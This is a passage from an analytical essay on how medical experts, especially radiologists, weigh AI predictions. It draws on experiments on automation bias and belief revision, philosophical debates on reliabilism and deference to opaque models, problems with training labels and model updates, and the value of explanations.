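A radiologist may have a low b because she reasons badly about the AI's prediction, or because she reasons well but believes the AI is worse than it is. Agarwal and colleagues do not determine which. They told participants how well the AI performed and showed them its output for fifty example patients, and only 16 percent of those who answered a closing survey thought it was inaccurate. But a radiologist can know that a tool is accurate without knowing how much of its evidence she already has.

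The experiment also gave radiologists little opportunity to question the AI's outputs the way the lung radiologists did. A probability, like a bone-age estimate, does not show them where to look. The equation describes how an expert weighs an output against the evidence she already has, but omits any new evidence the output prompts her to look for.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital may do better by not asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, depending on the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and tried different costs for a missed diagnosis.

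For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, but in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI should still decide the cases where its predictions are confident. Radiologists do better on those cases when they see its prediction, but still worse than the AI alone.

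The results would be very different if radiologists reasoned perfectly. If a missed diagnosis is assumed to cost $10,000, the AI alone would then decide only 21 percent of cases, and radiologists would use its predictions in all the others. The case for having radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on radiologists' errors in updating, and it would weaken if training could correct them.

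Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes the three arrangements they propose. In the first, the AI prepares a patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan. In the second, the radiologist reads the scan and the AI then writes the report. In the third, which is closest to the calculation, the AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest. For example, an AI might clear normal scans and pass on only the abnormal ones. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to try these arrangements in pilot programs first.

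Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists has practical problems. The calculation deals with one condition at a time, but an AI's confidence can be high for a patient's lungs and low for the heart. A radiologist who knows that the AI handles the easy cases can also infer that its confidence was low on hers, so she still gets some information from it. And if the AI makes a confident error on a scan that no radiologist reads, there is no radiologist to catch it.

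Dividing cases between the radiologist and the model also avoids the problem of revision without solving it. The hospital gets better diagnoses by making sure the radiologist rarely has to weigh an output that conflicts with her own view, but she can't revise her knowledge from predictions she never sees.

### When the AI contradicts a confident view

The equation may also misdescribe how people change their minds. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 people in the United States looked at photographs of 160 faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the AI's answers.) The experiment yielded 60,252 pairs of beliefs from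 before and after the AI's answer. The AI was right about 76 percent of the time. Participants were right 62 percent of the time before they saw its answer and 66 percent afterwards.

Participants did not change their estimates in 79 percent of cases. They changed them mostly when the AI contradicted them, and by the most when they had been most certain. When the AI answered "over", participants who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10 percent or less raised their average estimate from 2.5 percent to 32 percent. Those who had been just below 50 percent raised theirs by only about 8 points.

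Bayes' rule predicts the opposite pattern. The AI answered "over" for about 83 percent of the people who were over 21 and 30 percent of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. After seeing that answer, someone who had put the chance that a person was over 21 at 45 percent should raise it to about 69 percent, a rise of 24 points. Someone who started at 2.5 percent should rise only to about 7 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent to about 23. Multiplying the odds by the same ratio changes a probability a lot in the middle of the scale and very little near the ends, so a person who is nearly certain should need very strong evidence to change their mind.

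Adjusting b and d does not solve this, because the changes still shrink toward zero near the ends of the scale. If we allow for overlapping evidence, the likelihood ratio can differ from face to face, and Bayes' rule can accommodate almost any change. But if a person's estimate is exactly zero, their odds stay at zero whatever the ratio is, whereas participants often moved a long way from the very ends of the scale.

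Kovach and colleagues found that a much simpler rule described the averages better. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI agrees with them and move part of the way toward 50 percent if it disagrees. The best-fitting move was a little over half of the way, which would take someone from 2.5 percent to about 29 percent. With one adjustable number, the rule captured 91 percent of the predictable variation in the data, compared with 42 percent for the Bayesian form, which has three.

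One reason for doubt is that participants typically gave their first estimate in about four seconds. Someone who drags a slider to 2 percent may just mean that the person looks young. If they really thought the chance was 20 percent, Bayes' rule would take them to about 41 percent, and a move to 32 percent would not be unusual. Kovach and colleagues tried a version of the Bayesian form that treated the most extreme estimates as less extreme, and it still came last. The averages also don't describe everyone, since the Bayesian form was the better description for about a third of the participants.

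The large shifts also may not have been mistakes. Kovach and colleagues suggest that a contradiction may lead people to reconsider their first impression. A radiologist who was certain that a scan was clear may reasonably wonder, when the tool disagrees, whether she overlooked part of the image. She had assumed that she hadn't when she made her original estimate of 2 percent.

It is unclear whether professionals behave the same way, but Kovach and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Agarwal's radiologists and found suggestive evidence that they do. When the AI's prediction was fairly definite, radiologists revised their estimates more if it contradicted an extreme view than if their own view was moderate. This would fit the finding that the AI hurt the performance of radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent. But those radiologists saw a probability rather than a verdict,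 so it is harder to say when the AI contradicted them, for example whether a prediction of 35 percent contradicts an estimate of 10 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues report that their equation closely approximates a model with fewer built-in assumptions. But when they estimated the equation, they treated every probability below 5 percent as 5 percent and every probability above 95 percent as 95 percent. So their estimates of b and d provide little information about radiologists who were almost certain, and the two accounts differ most for those radiologists.

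### Following wrong advice

Other experiments seem to have found the opposite of automation neglect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

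*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81 to 25 percent, and very experienced ones from 82 to 46 percent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

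A wrong output can also affect how carefully an expert looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on what may be the same test of wrongly cleared mammograms that Hall described. The share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed them. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they collected less evidence of their own to weigh against the output, which is a different problem from giving the output too much weight.

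Large language models raise the same concern. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so making consultation optional did not protect them much.

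Results like these do not by themselves prove automation bias in the sense of the equation. The radiologist who goes from 30 to 65 percent because of an independent flag has updated correctly, even if the flag is a false alarm and moves her further from the truth. Anyone who gives a usually reliable tool the weight it deserves will do badly on the cases where it is wrong. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen the system get ten out of ten right. To find out whether they gave it too much weight, we would have to compare their performance across both correct and incorrect suggestions with the best they could have done.

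Both experiments also mainly compare wrong advice with right advice. The physicians in Pakistan all had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how they would have done without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a more informative study on this point, a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy below the baseline. Whether AI support makes experts less accurate overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong.

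### Why experts discount some outputs and follow others

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial much like the one in Pakistan but without planted errors. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, 50 physicians trained or practicing in the United States worked through written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

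The physicians in that trial apparently made too little use of good advice, while the physicians in Pakistan relied too much on bad advice. The same person could do both if she always moved halfway toward the recommendation. She would look stubborn in an experiment where the recommendations were good and gullible in one where many were wrong. Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, but still became less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

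People's beliefs about the tool and themselves also matter. In the experiment with faces, participants who thought the AI was more accurate moved further toward its answer when it contradicted them, and those who were more confident in their own first estimates moved less. Agarwal and colleagues cite a further analysis in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. This is somewhat at odds with Dratsch's finding that experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, although that is a different skill from benefiting from outputs in general.

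The order of events may matter too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. This supports the practice at the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, where radiologists read the scan before consulting the AI. But order cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's prediction when they first read a scan, and their results were similar to those of the radiologists who had already given an estimate without it.

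*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The bone-age radiologist is a counterexample. She kept her own estimate, presumably because she trusted her own reading. Outputs that are hard to check may sway unsure experts but not confident ones.

Telling experts how accurate a model is may not be enough to correct how far they move toward its outputs. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how often the AI was right overall, and how often it was right for people over and under 21. These participants revised their estimates in much the same way as those who weren't told. Participants can't tell from an overall accuracy rate whether the AI is likely to be right about a particular face, or whether it has detected anything they missed.

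Information about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The researchers obtained these ratings by averaging those of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only in combination, but the traffic light probably accounts for most of the improvement, since general accuracy figures made so little difference to the participants judging faces. In Bayesian terms, it gave the physicians a rough likelihood ratio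 for each recommendation rather than one for the whole model. It would help less with mistakes the models tend to share, because the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

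## Whether a good track record is reason enough to defer

The traffic light beside ChatGPT's recommendations gave physicians some idea of when to trust the advice, though it explained nothing about the patient. An expert could go further and stop weighing outputs, accepting a model's answer whenever it conflicts with hers if the model is right more often than she is. Anyone who recommends this has to show that she would be justified in believing an answer that comes without reasons. Some philosophers also think that she should set her own reasons aside when she defers, which is harder to defend.

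### Justification without understanding

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a view called process reliabilism. One of his examples is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but we can't expect the same from a bad machine that made a good cup by luck. The person drinking the coffee does not need to know how the machine works.

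Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medicine with an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, medical staff are justified in trusting that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, even though nobody can follow how it arrived at the dose. The position is called computational reliabilism, and the argument for it goes roughly like this:

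1. A belief is justified if it results from a process that mostly produces true beliefs.
2. A computer model can be such a process even if nobody can follow its steps.
3. People can find out whether a particular model is reliable from evidence outside the model, in the form of "reliability indicators".
4. So a user who has good indicators can be justified in believing an output without knowing how the model produced it.

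Traditional reliabilists don't need the third premise, because for them it is enough that the process is reliable, whether or not anyone has checked. Durán and Formanek added it because the traditional view cannot explain why scientists put so much effort into testing their simulations.

Durán and Formanek list four indicators. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that a program correctly solves the equations behind it and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build different models of the same thing and check whether the results agree. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5 to 10 percent more of the population falling ill. The third is the past successes and failures of the methods used in the model, and the fourth is expert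 judgment. They consider expert judgment rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

A published accuracy figure counts as validation, but Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that it is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on about 1,850 photos. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán still thinks that nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal because the network classifies him as one. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network could use only features such as the distance between a person's eyes. Durán therefore wants a model to score highly, fit with what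 its field already knows, and survive scrutiny by other scientists.

This seems to conflict with the first premise, since the network did produce mostly true answers. Durán replies that reliability means a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and a past score is only evidence of that tendency. He doubts the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photos. So the radiologist needs a reason, beyond the published score, to think her patients are like the ones in the test.

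The third premise may also lead to a regress. Durán and Jongsma object that a program that explains a black box may be opaque too, so we need a reason to trust its explanation. But we also need a reason to trust a test that shows a model to be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. In practice, a hospital will stop at a test that it has no particular reason to doubt.

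Even if all four steps hold, they justify believing a prediction but not yet acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of blood infection in a premature baby. One physician might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both could accept the prediction and be acting for the sake of safety. Something similar may hold in law. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on English law, argues that better statistics alone cannot oblige doctors to adopt an AI.

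More importantly for the radiologist, her own reading also comes from a fairly reliable process. If she says "no nodule" and the tool circles a spot, reliabilism seems to justify both beliefs. The natural answer is to trust the more reliable source, but Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that it is seldom clear which source that is. A tool may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in one neighborhood or on one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) contains a more modest version of computational reliabilism, in which reliability gives people defeasible reasons to use an output in further deliberation. A defeasible reason is one that other evidence can outweigh or undermine, so the radiologist could take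 the circle into account and still conclude that there is no nodule.

### Why mixing in her own reasons might make things worse

Defenders of preemption want her to go further and let the tool's verdict replace her own reasons. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes the philosopher Arnon Keren, who describes an authority's word as a reason "for disregarding other relevant evidence". The main argument for this, from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will probably be less accurate whenever you let your own reasons pull you away from its verdict. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this argument to AI.

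Suppose a radiologist and a tool judge the same 100 spots. Both are right on 74 and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 22, where the tool is right on 16 and the radiologist on 6. Overall, the tool is right 90 percent of the time and the radiologist 80 percent. If she sides with the tool in a random half of the disagreements, she can expect to get 85 right, which is better than ignoring the tool but worse than always deferring to it.

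Now suppose that in 5 of the 22 conflicts she has an old scan that the tool did not have. The old scan shows whether the spot has grown, and in these 5 cases she is right 4 times and the tool once. She would do better to trust her own judgment in these 5 cases and defer in the other 17 than to defer in all 22.

| What she does when they conflict | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 80 |
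| Sides with the tool half the time, at random | 85 |
| Always defers to the tool | 90 |
| Defers unless she has an old scan | 93 |

So the argument for preemption fails if she has evidence that the source lacks and can tell when she has it. But her advantage is small. In the 17 ordinary conflicts, the tool is right 15 times and she is right twice. If she also overrules the tool in four of those because she wrongly thinks she has evidence it lacks, she can expect to lose about three correct answers, which puts her back at 90.

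Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would expect to do at least as well as by deferring to the model. The track-record argument is therefore best understood as advice for people who weigh evidence badly, and the errors that Agarwal and colleagues found suggest that radiologists are among them.

### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange takes three standard objections to preemption and argues that all of them get worse when the authority is an opaque model.

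First, even a very good authority can miss something that a less expert person knows. We can often find out what a human authority overlooked, but users of an opaque model with an impressive record may assume that it has taken their own reasons into account. In the example, the radiologist would look at the old scan, assume that the tool had accounted for it, and defer in exactly the cases where she shouldn't.

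The second objection is that people who have learned to defer can get stuck with a bad authority. A member of a misguided community who always defers to its leaders has no way of finding out that they are wrong. People can sometimes spot a bad human authority by incoherent arguments or obvious bias, but Lange points out that a model doesn't hesitate, express doubt or show reasoning that somebody could find fault with. (This fits the circle on the lung scan better than it fits a chatbot, which can express doubt, although the doubt may not track its real chances of being wrong.)

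The third objection is that preemption cuts people off from the basis of their own beliefs. A student who gives up her view for her professor's can usually learn some of the professor's reasons, but a doctor who defers to an opaque model gives up her medical reasoning about the case and gets a verdict without reasons.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, in which the output counts as a weighty reason alongside the expert's own. In practice, he proposes that she should defer by default to a system that has proved itself superior, and withhold or reconsider her deference under any of four conditions:

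- The question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. If none of the conditions holds, a radiologist defers, and her own reading of the scan doesn't affect the verdict. The radiologist who gets 93 spots right follows a rule of this kind, and she never blends her view with the tool's when the two conflict. Unlike strict preemption, the rule still requires her to look for exceptions, which she can't do without thinking about the case herself. Lange expects this to help experts keep their skills, though he offers no evidence that it does.

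The rule also applies only to authorities, which for Lange have to be in a substantially better position than the people who defer to them. A tool that finds nodules about as often as radiologists do would not qualify. In 2025 he thought that few AI systems met his requirements, but that some narrow imaging tools came close if they had gone through rigorous clinical testing.

### Can she tell what the model missed?

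Lange's fourth condition decided the example, but it seems useless when a model is opaque. If a radiologist can't see what the model considered, it is unclear how she could know what it failed to consider.

Whether a doctor should defer to a tool with a good track record depends on what kind of evidence she has. She may not know how the tool processes a scan, but she can find out what goes into it from a list of inputs, which a vendor can provide for even the most opaque network. If the tool gets only today's images, its output doesn't account for contextual information such as the old scan or the patient's description of a persistent cough.

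The list does not help with evidence in the scan itself. The two pediatric radiologists who wondered whether the bone-age tool relied on the wrist bones knew that it had been given the whole hand, but they could not find out whether it had used the wrist. If a radiologist thinks a spot looks like a vessel because of its shape, the tool had access to the same shape, and she cannot tell whether it discounted the shape for a good reason or never detected it.

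Inputs can also carry information indirectly. A model that doesn't receive a patient's cough as an input may still pick up signs of the same pneumonia in the image, in which case the cough adds less than the radiologist thinks. So she can tell from the list of inputs that a fact was missing, but not how much difference it would have made. Lange suggests that she could ask the AI for an updated assessment that includes her reasons. That would show her how much her reasons matter if the system accepted new information, but the lung tool only draws circles.

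Lange requires only that the system plausibly did not consider the expert's reasons. An expert who wants to disagree can nearly always think of something the model plausibly missed, and in the arithmetic above, four unjustified exceptions were enough to wipe out the benefit of five justified ones. The condition would be safer if it covered only facts that were demonstrably absent from the inputs and that experts already know to matter for the diagnosis, such as five years without growth.

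### Asking a second human

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, would rather not leave the decision to the physician and the model. They start from disagreement between two physicians. Philosophers call a disagreement between people with the same evidence and similar competence "peer disagreement". On one common view, each peer should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own. In medicine, the two can also exchange reasons until one convinces the other or they agree that they need more tests.

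Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI cannot be a peer in this sense, because it neither offers reasons nor responds to them. The physician needs a justification to dismiss a system that is usually accurate, but she can't find out what she would have to refute. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which she needs to do nothing further if the AI confirms her diagnosis, but has to get a second opinion from another physician if it contradicts her.

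They compare the AI to a colleague who disagrees with a physician's diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it with him. Even if he had an excellent record, they say, we would not let the physician simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. The comparison works better for responsibility than for belief, because if the colleague was usually right, his diagnosis is still evidence about the patient. The physician should therefore become less confident in her own.

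In the interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some experienced clinicians said they consulted AI about possible melanomas when they were still unsure, much as they would ask a colleague. They disagreed about whether to regard it as a more knowledgeable colleague, an equal, or a less knowledgeable one. One general practitioner called it "swarm intelligence" because of all the data behind it.

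The rule would take up a lot of physicians' time in some departments. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, conflicts were so common that most cases would need a second physician. Pozzi and colleagues point out that there may also be no time to consult one. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician wants to monitor the patient without treatment. The decision is urgent, and a second physician might recommend a different treatment from either.

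Pozzi and colleagues add that a disagreement between physician and AI doesn't always have to be settled in favor of one of them. After seeing the AI's recommendation, the physician might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had suggested. This is a sensible point about treatments, but it helps less with diagnoses. A spot either is a nodule or isn't, so the radiologist can compromise only on how sure she is.

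A second physician also may not improve the verdict. In the example with 100 spots, a colleague with the same training who looks at the same scan may well make the same mistakes. If he sides with the radiologist in all 22 conflicts, the two of them outvote the tool and get 80 spots right, whereas deferring to it would have got them 90. He is more useful if he has a different specialty or looks for evidence that the radiologist didn't have.

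Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object to the other half of the rule, which leaves cases of agreement unreviewed. They argue that a physician has just as much to justify when the AI agrees with her as when it disagrees. In the example, the rule would do nothing about the 4 spots that both she and the tool got wrong. But finding those 4 would mean reviewing all 78 cases of agreement, which is more than three times as much work as reviewing the conflicts.

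The rule also assumes that the physician has formed her own opinion first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that she might look at the AI's diagnosis and then work backwards to a matching one. They suggest building systems that respond only after she has entered her own diagnosis.

### What can undermine a track record

So far the tool's 90 percent accuracy has been assumed. Measuring it requires knowing the right answers, and in medicine those often come from other experts. Pozzi and colleagues describe an argument by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens that deferring to an algorithm can seem reasonable because developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several expert clinicians. Such a model may well outperform an individual expert, because the experts' individual errors partly cancel out. But it will tend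 to repeat any mistake that most of them share, and the test will count that mistake as a correct answer.

Lange cites a 2021 critique of this practice by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, whose subtitle refers to the dangers of training and evaluating AI tools on experts' "know-what". Errors in the experts' labels can hide how accurate a tool is. Suppose a panel of experts labels 100 scans and gets 10 of them wrong, and a tool agrees with the panel on 90. The tool's published accuracy would be 90 percent, but it would be right about all 100 scans if it disagreed with the panel on exactly the 10 that the panel got wrong, and about only 80 if it disagreed on 10 others.

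The choice of standard matters most when someone uses a performance figure to decide who should defer to whom. The AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested, for example, beat most of the radiologists by one standard but fewer than half of them by another. The problem is smaller where a later test can settle the diagnosis, as a biopsy often can. For an estimate such as bone age, the best available check may be another expert with an atlas.

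A record can also be accurate and out of date. Hatherley describes several ways in which a model's patients can drift away from the ones it was trained on, which computer scientists call dataset shift. A hospital may change the software that organizes its records. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different diseases with them. A celebrity may announce a rare illness, so that many more people come in to be tested for it. Or the model may move to a new place. Durán reports that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgment of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. (Whether the doctors or the system were right is, again, a question about labels.)

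The usual remedy for dataset shift is to retrain the model on newer data, but this causes what Hatherley calls "update opacity", where experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and get one diagnosis, then enter the same symptoms for a similar patient after an update and get another. The newer diagnosis may not be better, because retraining can improve a model overall and still make it worse for some patients.

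Human experts' opinions and clinical guidelines change too. Hatherley replies that a colleague can usually explain why he would now treat the same case differently. He also notes that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital rules on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful.

Updates are a particular problem for experts who have learned when to rely on a tool. Hatherley cites 2019 work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted users' understanding of a system, and the joint performance of people and AI dropped until the users adjusted. Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version classifies 90 of 100 spots correctly and the new one 92, but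 the new one gets 6 of the original 90 wrong. The score is 84/90, or about 93 percent. The tool is more accurate overall, but a radiologist who trusts it from experience will now be misled on those 6 spots.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an imaginary case in emergency stroke care. An AI system recommends whether to treat patients on site, transfer them to a specialist center or keep monitoring them. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model. Its overall performance improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms and changes its recommendation more often in borderline cases. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update follows a recommendation to keep monitoring a patient who should have been transferred.

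Telling doctors about every update would overwhelm them with notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider measure properties of the system, such as its accuracy and its stability across groups of patients, after each update and compare the results with those from when the system was first deployed. In the simplest version, the provider adds up the sizes of the differences and alerts users if the total exceeds a threshold. In the stroke case, a banner would tell doctors that recommendations for patients over 75 might have changed. This is practical, but it only detects changes in what the provider chose to measure. If the provider tracked overall accuracy and nothing about age, the update would look like a small improvement and might never trigger the banner.

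Before deferring to a tool with a good record, an expert therefore needs to know who supplied the answers it was scored against, whether the patients it was tested on were like hers, and whether the record is for the version she is using. The hospital and the vendor should do most of this checking, since a radiologist with three minutes per patient can't.

### Is deferring a way of revising one's knowledge?

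Reliabilism suggests an answer for the pediatric radiologist who could not say how she knew that a bone age was 11 years and 8 months. She could say that the tool's estimates for children like this one usually fall within a certain number of months of a sound reference, and that the hospital has checked this for the current version. If both claims are true, she has a good reason for her belief, although it is a reason about the tool and not about the child's bones. If the margin is six months, she is entitled to believe that the bone age is between 11 years 2 months and 12 years 2 months, but not that it is exactly 11 years 8 months.

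Deference of this kind can be real revision, because the radiologist's belief about the patient changes in response to evidence. One way to distinguish it from mere compliance is to ask how she would respond if the evidence about the tool changed. If she heard that the vendor had replaced the model overnight, or that nobody had tested it on children with her patient's condition, she should become less sure of the estimate. A radiologist who leaves the number in the report because the software put it there has adopted a verdict without revising her beliefs, so she would have no reason to react to such news.

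Even well-founded deference may not lead to a lasting revision. A radiologist who mistook a nodule for a blood vessel and then deferred to the tool still doesn't know what misled her, and under strict preemption she shouldn't even go back over her reasons. On Lange's view, she has to go back over them to check whether an exception applies, and she might then notice that the spot stops abruptly from one image to the next.

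## Whether explanations help experts revise correctly

A radiologist who defers to a tool because of its track record still doesn't know what she overlooked. If the tool also explained its answer, she might be able to find her mistake, or the tool's. That is the hope behind explainable AI, the field that develops ways to make models' outputs understandable. But in most experiments so far, explanations have done more to persuade people to follow a model than to help them notice when it is wrong.

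### What an expert can check with an explanation

Most explanations of black boxes are post hoc, meaning that a second method produces them by approximating how the model behaves. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes several common types. A saliency map is an overlay that highlights the areas of an image that most influenced the output. Feature weights show how much each fact in a patient's record influenced it. In SHAP, one version of this method, the weights add up to the difference between the prediction for this patient and the average prediction. If the model's average prediction is a 15 percent risk of dying and its prediction for this patient is 40 percent, SHAP might attribute 15 of the extra 25 points to low blood pressure and 10 to age.

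A system can also show similar past patients and what happened to them. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, and a language model now usually writes it.

| Explanation | Example | What the expert can check |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A colored patch near a rib | Whether anything abnormal is visible there |
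| Feature weights | Low blood pressure added 15 points to the risk | Whether the reading is correct and matters for this patient |
| Similar past cases | Of 100 similar patients, 30 died | Whether those patients really resemble this one |
| Counterfactual | Without kidney disease, the model would have recommended more fluid | Whether the patient has kidney disease, and whether it should affect the treatment |
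| Written rationale | The spot stops abruptly from one image to the next | Whether it does |

Everything in the right-hand column is about the patient. The explanations also describe the model, for example that low blood pressure raised its estimate, and the expert usually has to take those descriptions on trust. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models. They also quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, which would make the model unnecessary. Even an accurate saliency map shows only which pixels affected the output. If it highlights a rib, the radiologist can't tell whether the model mistook the rib for a nodule or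 used it to locate one nearby.

### The argument for giving experts reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu argue in *Critical Engagement* (2026) that doctors who can see a model's reasons can correct their own beliefs. They use "critical engagement" to mean that a practitioner assesses why a model made its recommendation, considers how those reasons bear on her own view, and then decides whether to change it.

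In one hypothetical case, a doctor favors one treatment while a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic predisposition to a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. If the model had wrongly linked the disease to the patient's ethnicity, she could have noticed that too. With an opaque model that has a better record than hers, she must either keep to her own treatment, which is probably the worse choice, or act against her own judgment without knowing what is wrong with it.

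Reasons can also help when the model's output matches the expert's judgment. In another of their examples, a nurse has a gut feeling that a patient who is struggling to breathe is in cardiac arrest, but can't say why. A model's output confirms it and gives the breathing pattern as the reason, so the nurse knows what to watch for next time. The lung radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed asked nothing further when the tool's results matched their own, and they had little to ask about because the tool was opaque.

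The argument holds only if the explanation is close to faithful and the practitioner can judge the reasons in it. Lim and colleagues accept that close-to-faithful explanations may be impossible for the most accurate models. Even when an explanation is faithful, the practitioner may be unable to judge its reasons. Lim and colleagues discuss a case from Muralidharan and colleagues in which a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man named Hal, partly because he likes badminton. They reply that badminton may stand in for an active lifestyle, and that Hal's doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he values. But the doctor would have to come up with this interpretation herself, and it doesn't obviously support the recommendation, since an active patient would presumably tolerate chemotherapy better.

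Other philosophers think careful testing matters much more than reasons. In medicine, results are often better established than the theories that explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because its outputs come with reasons means accepting avoidable harm to patients, and some have called that preference a "lethal prejudice".

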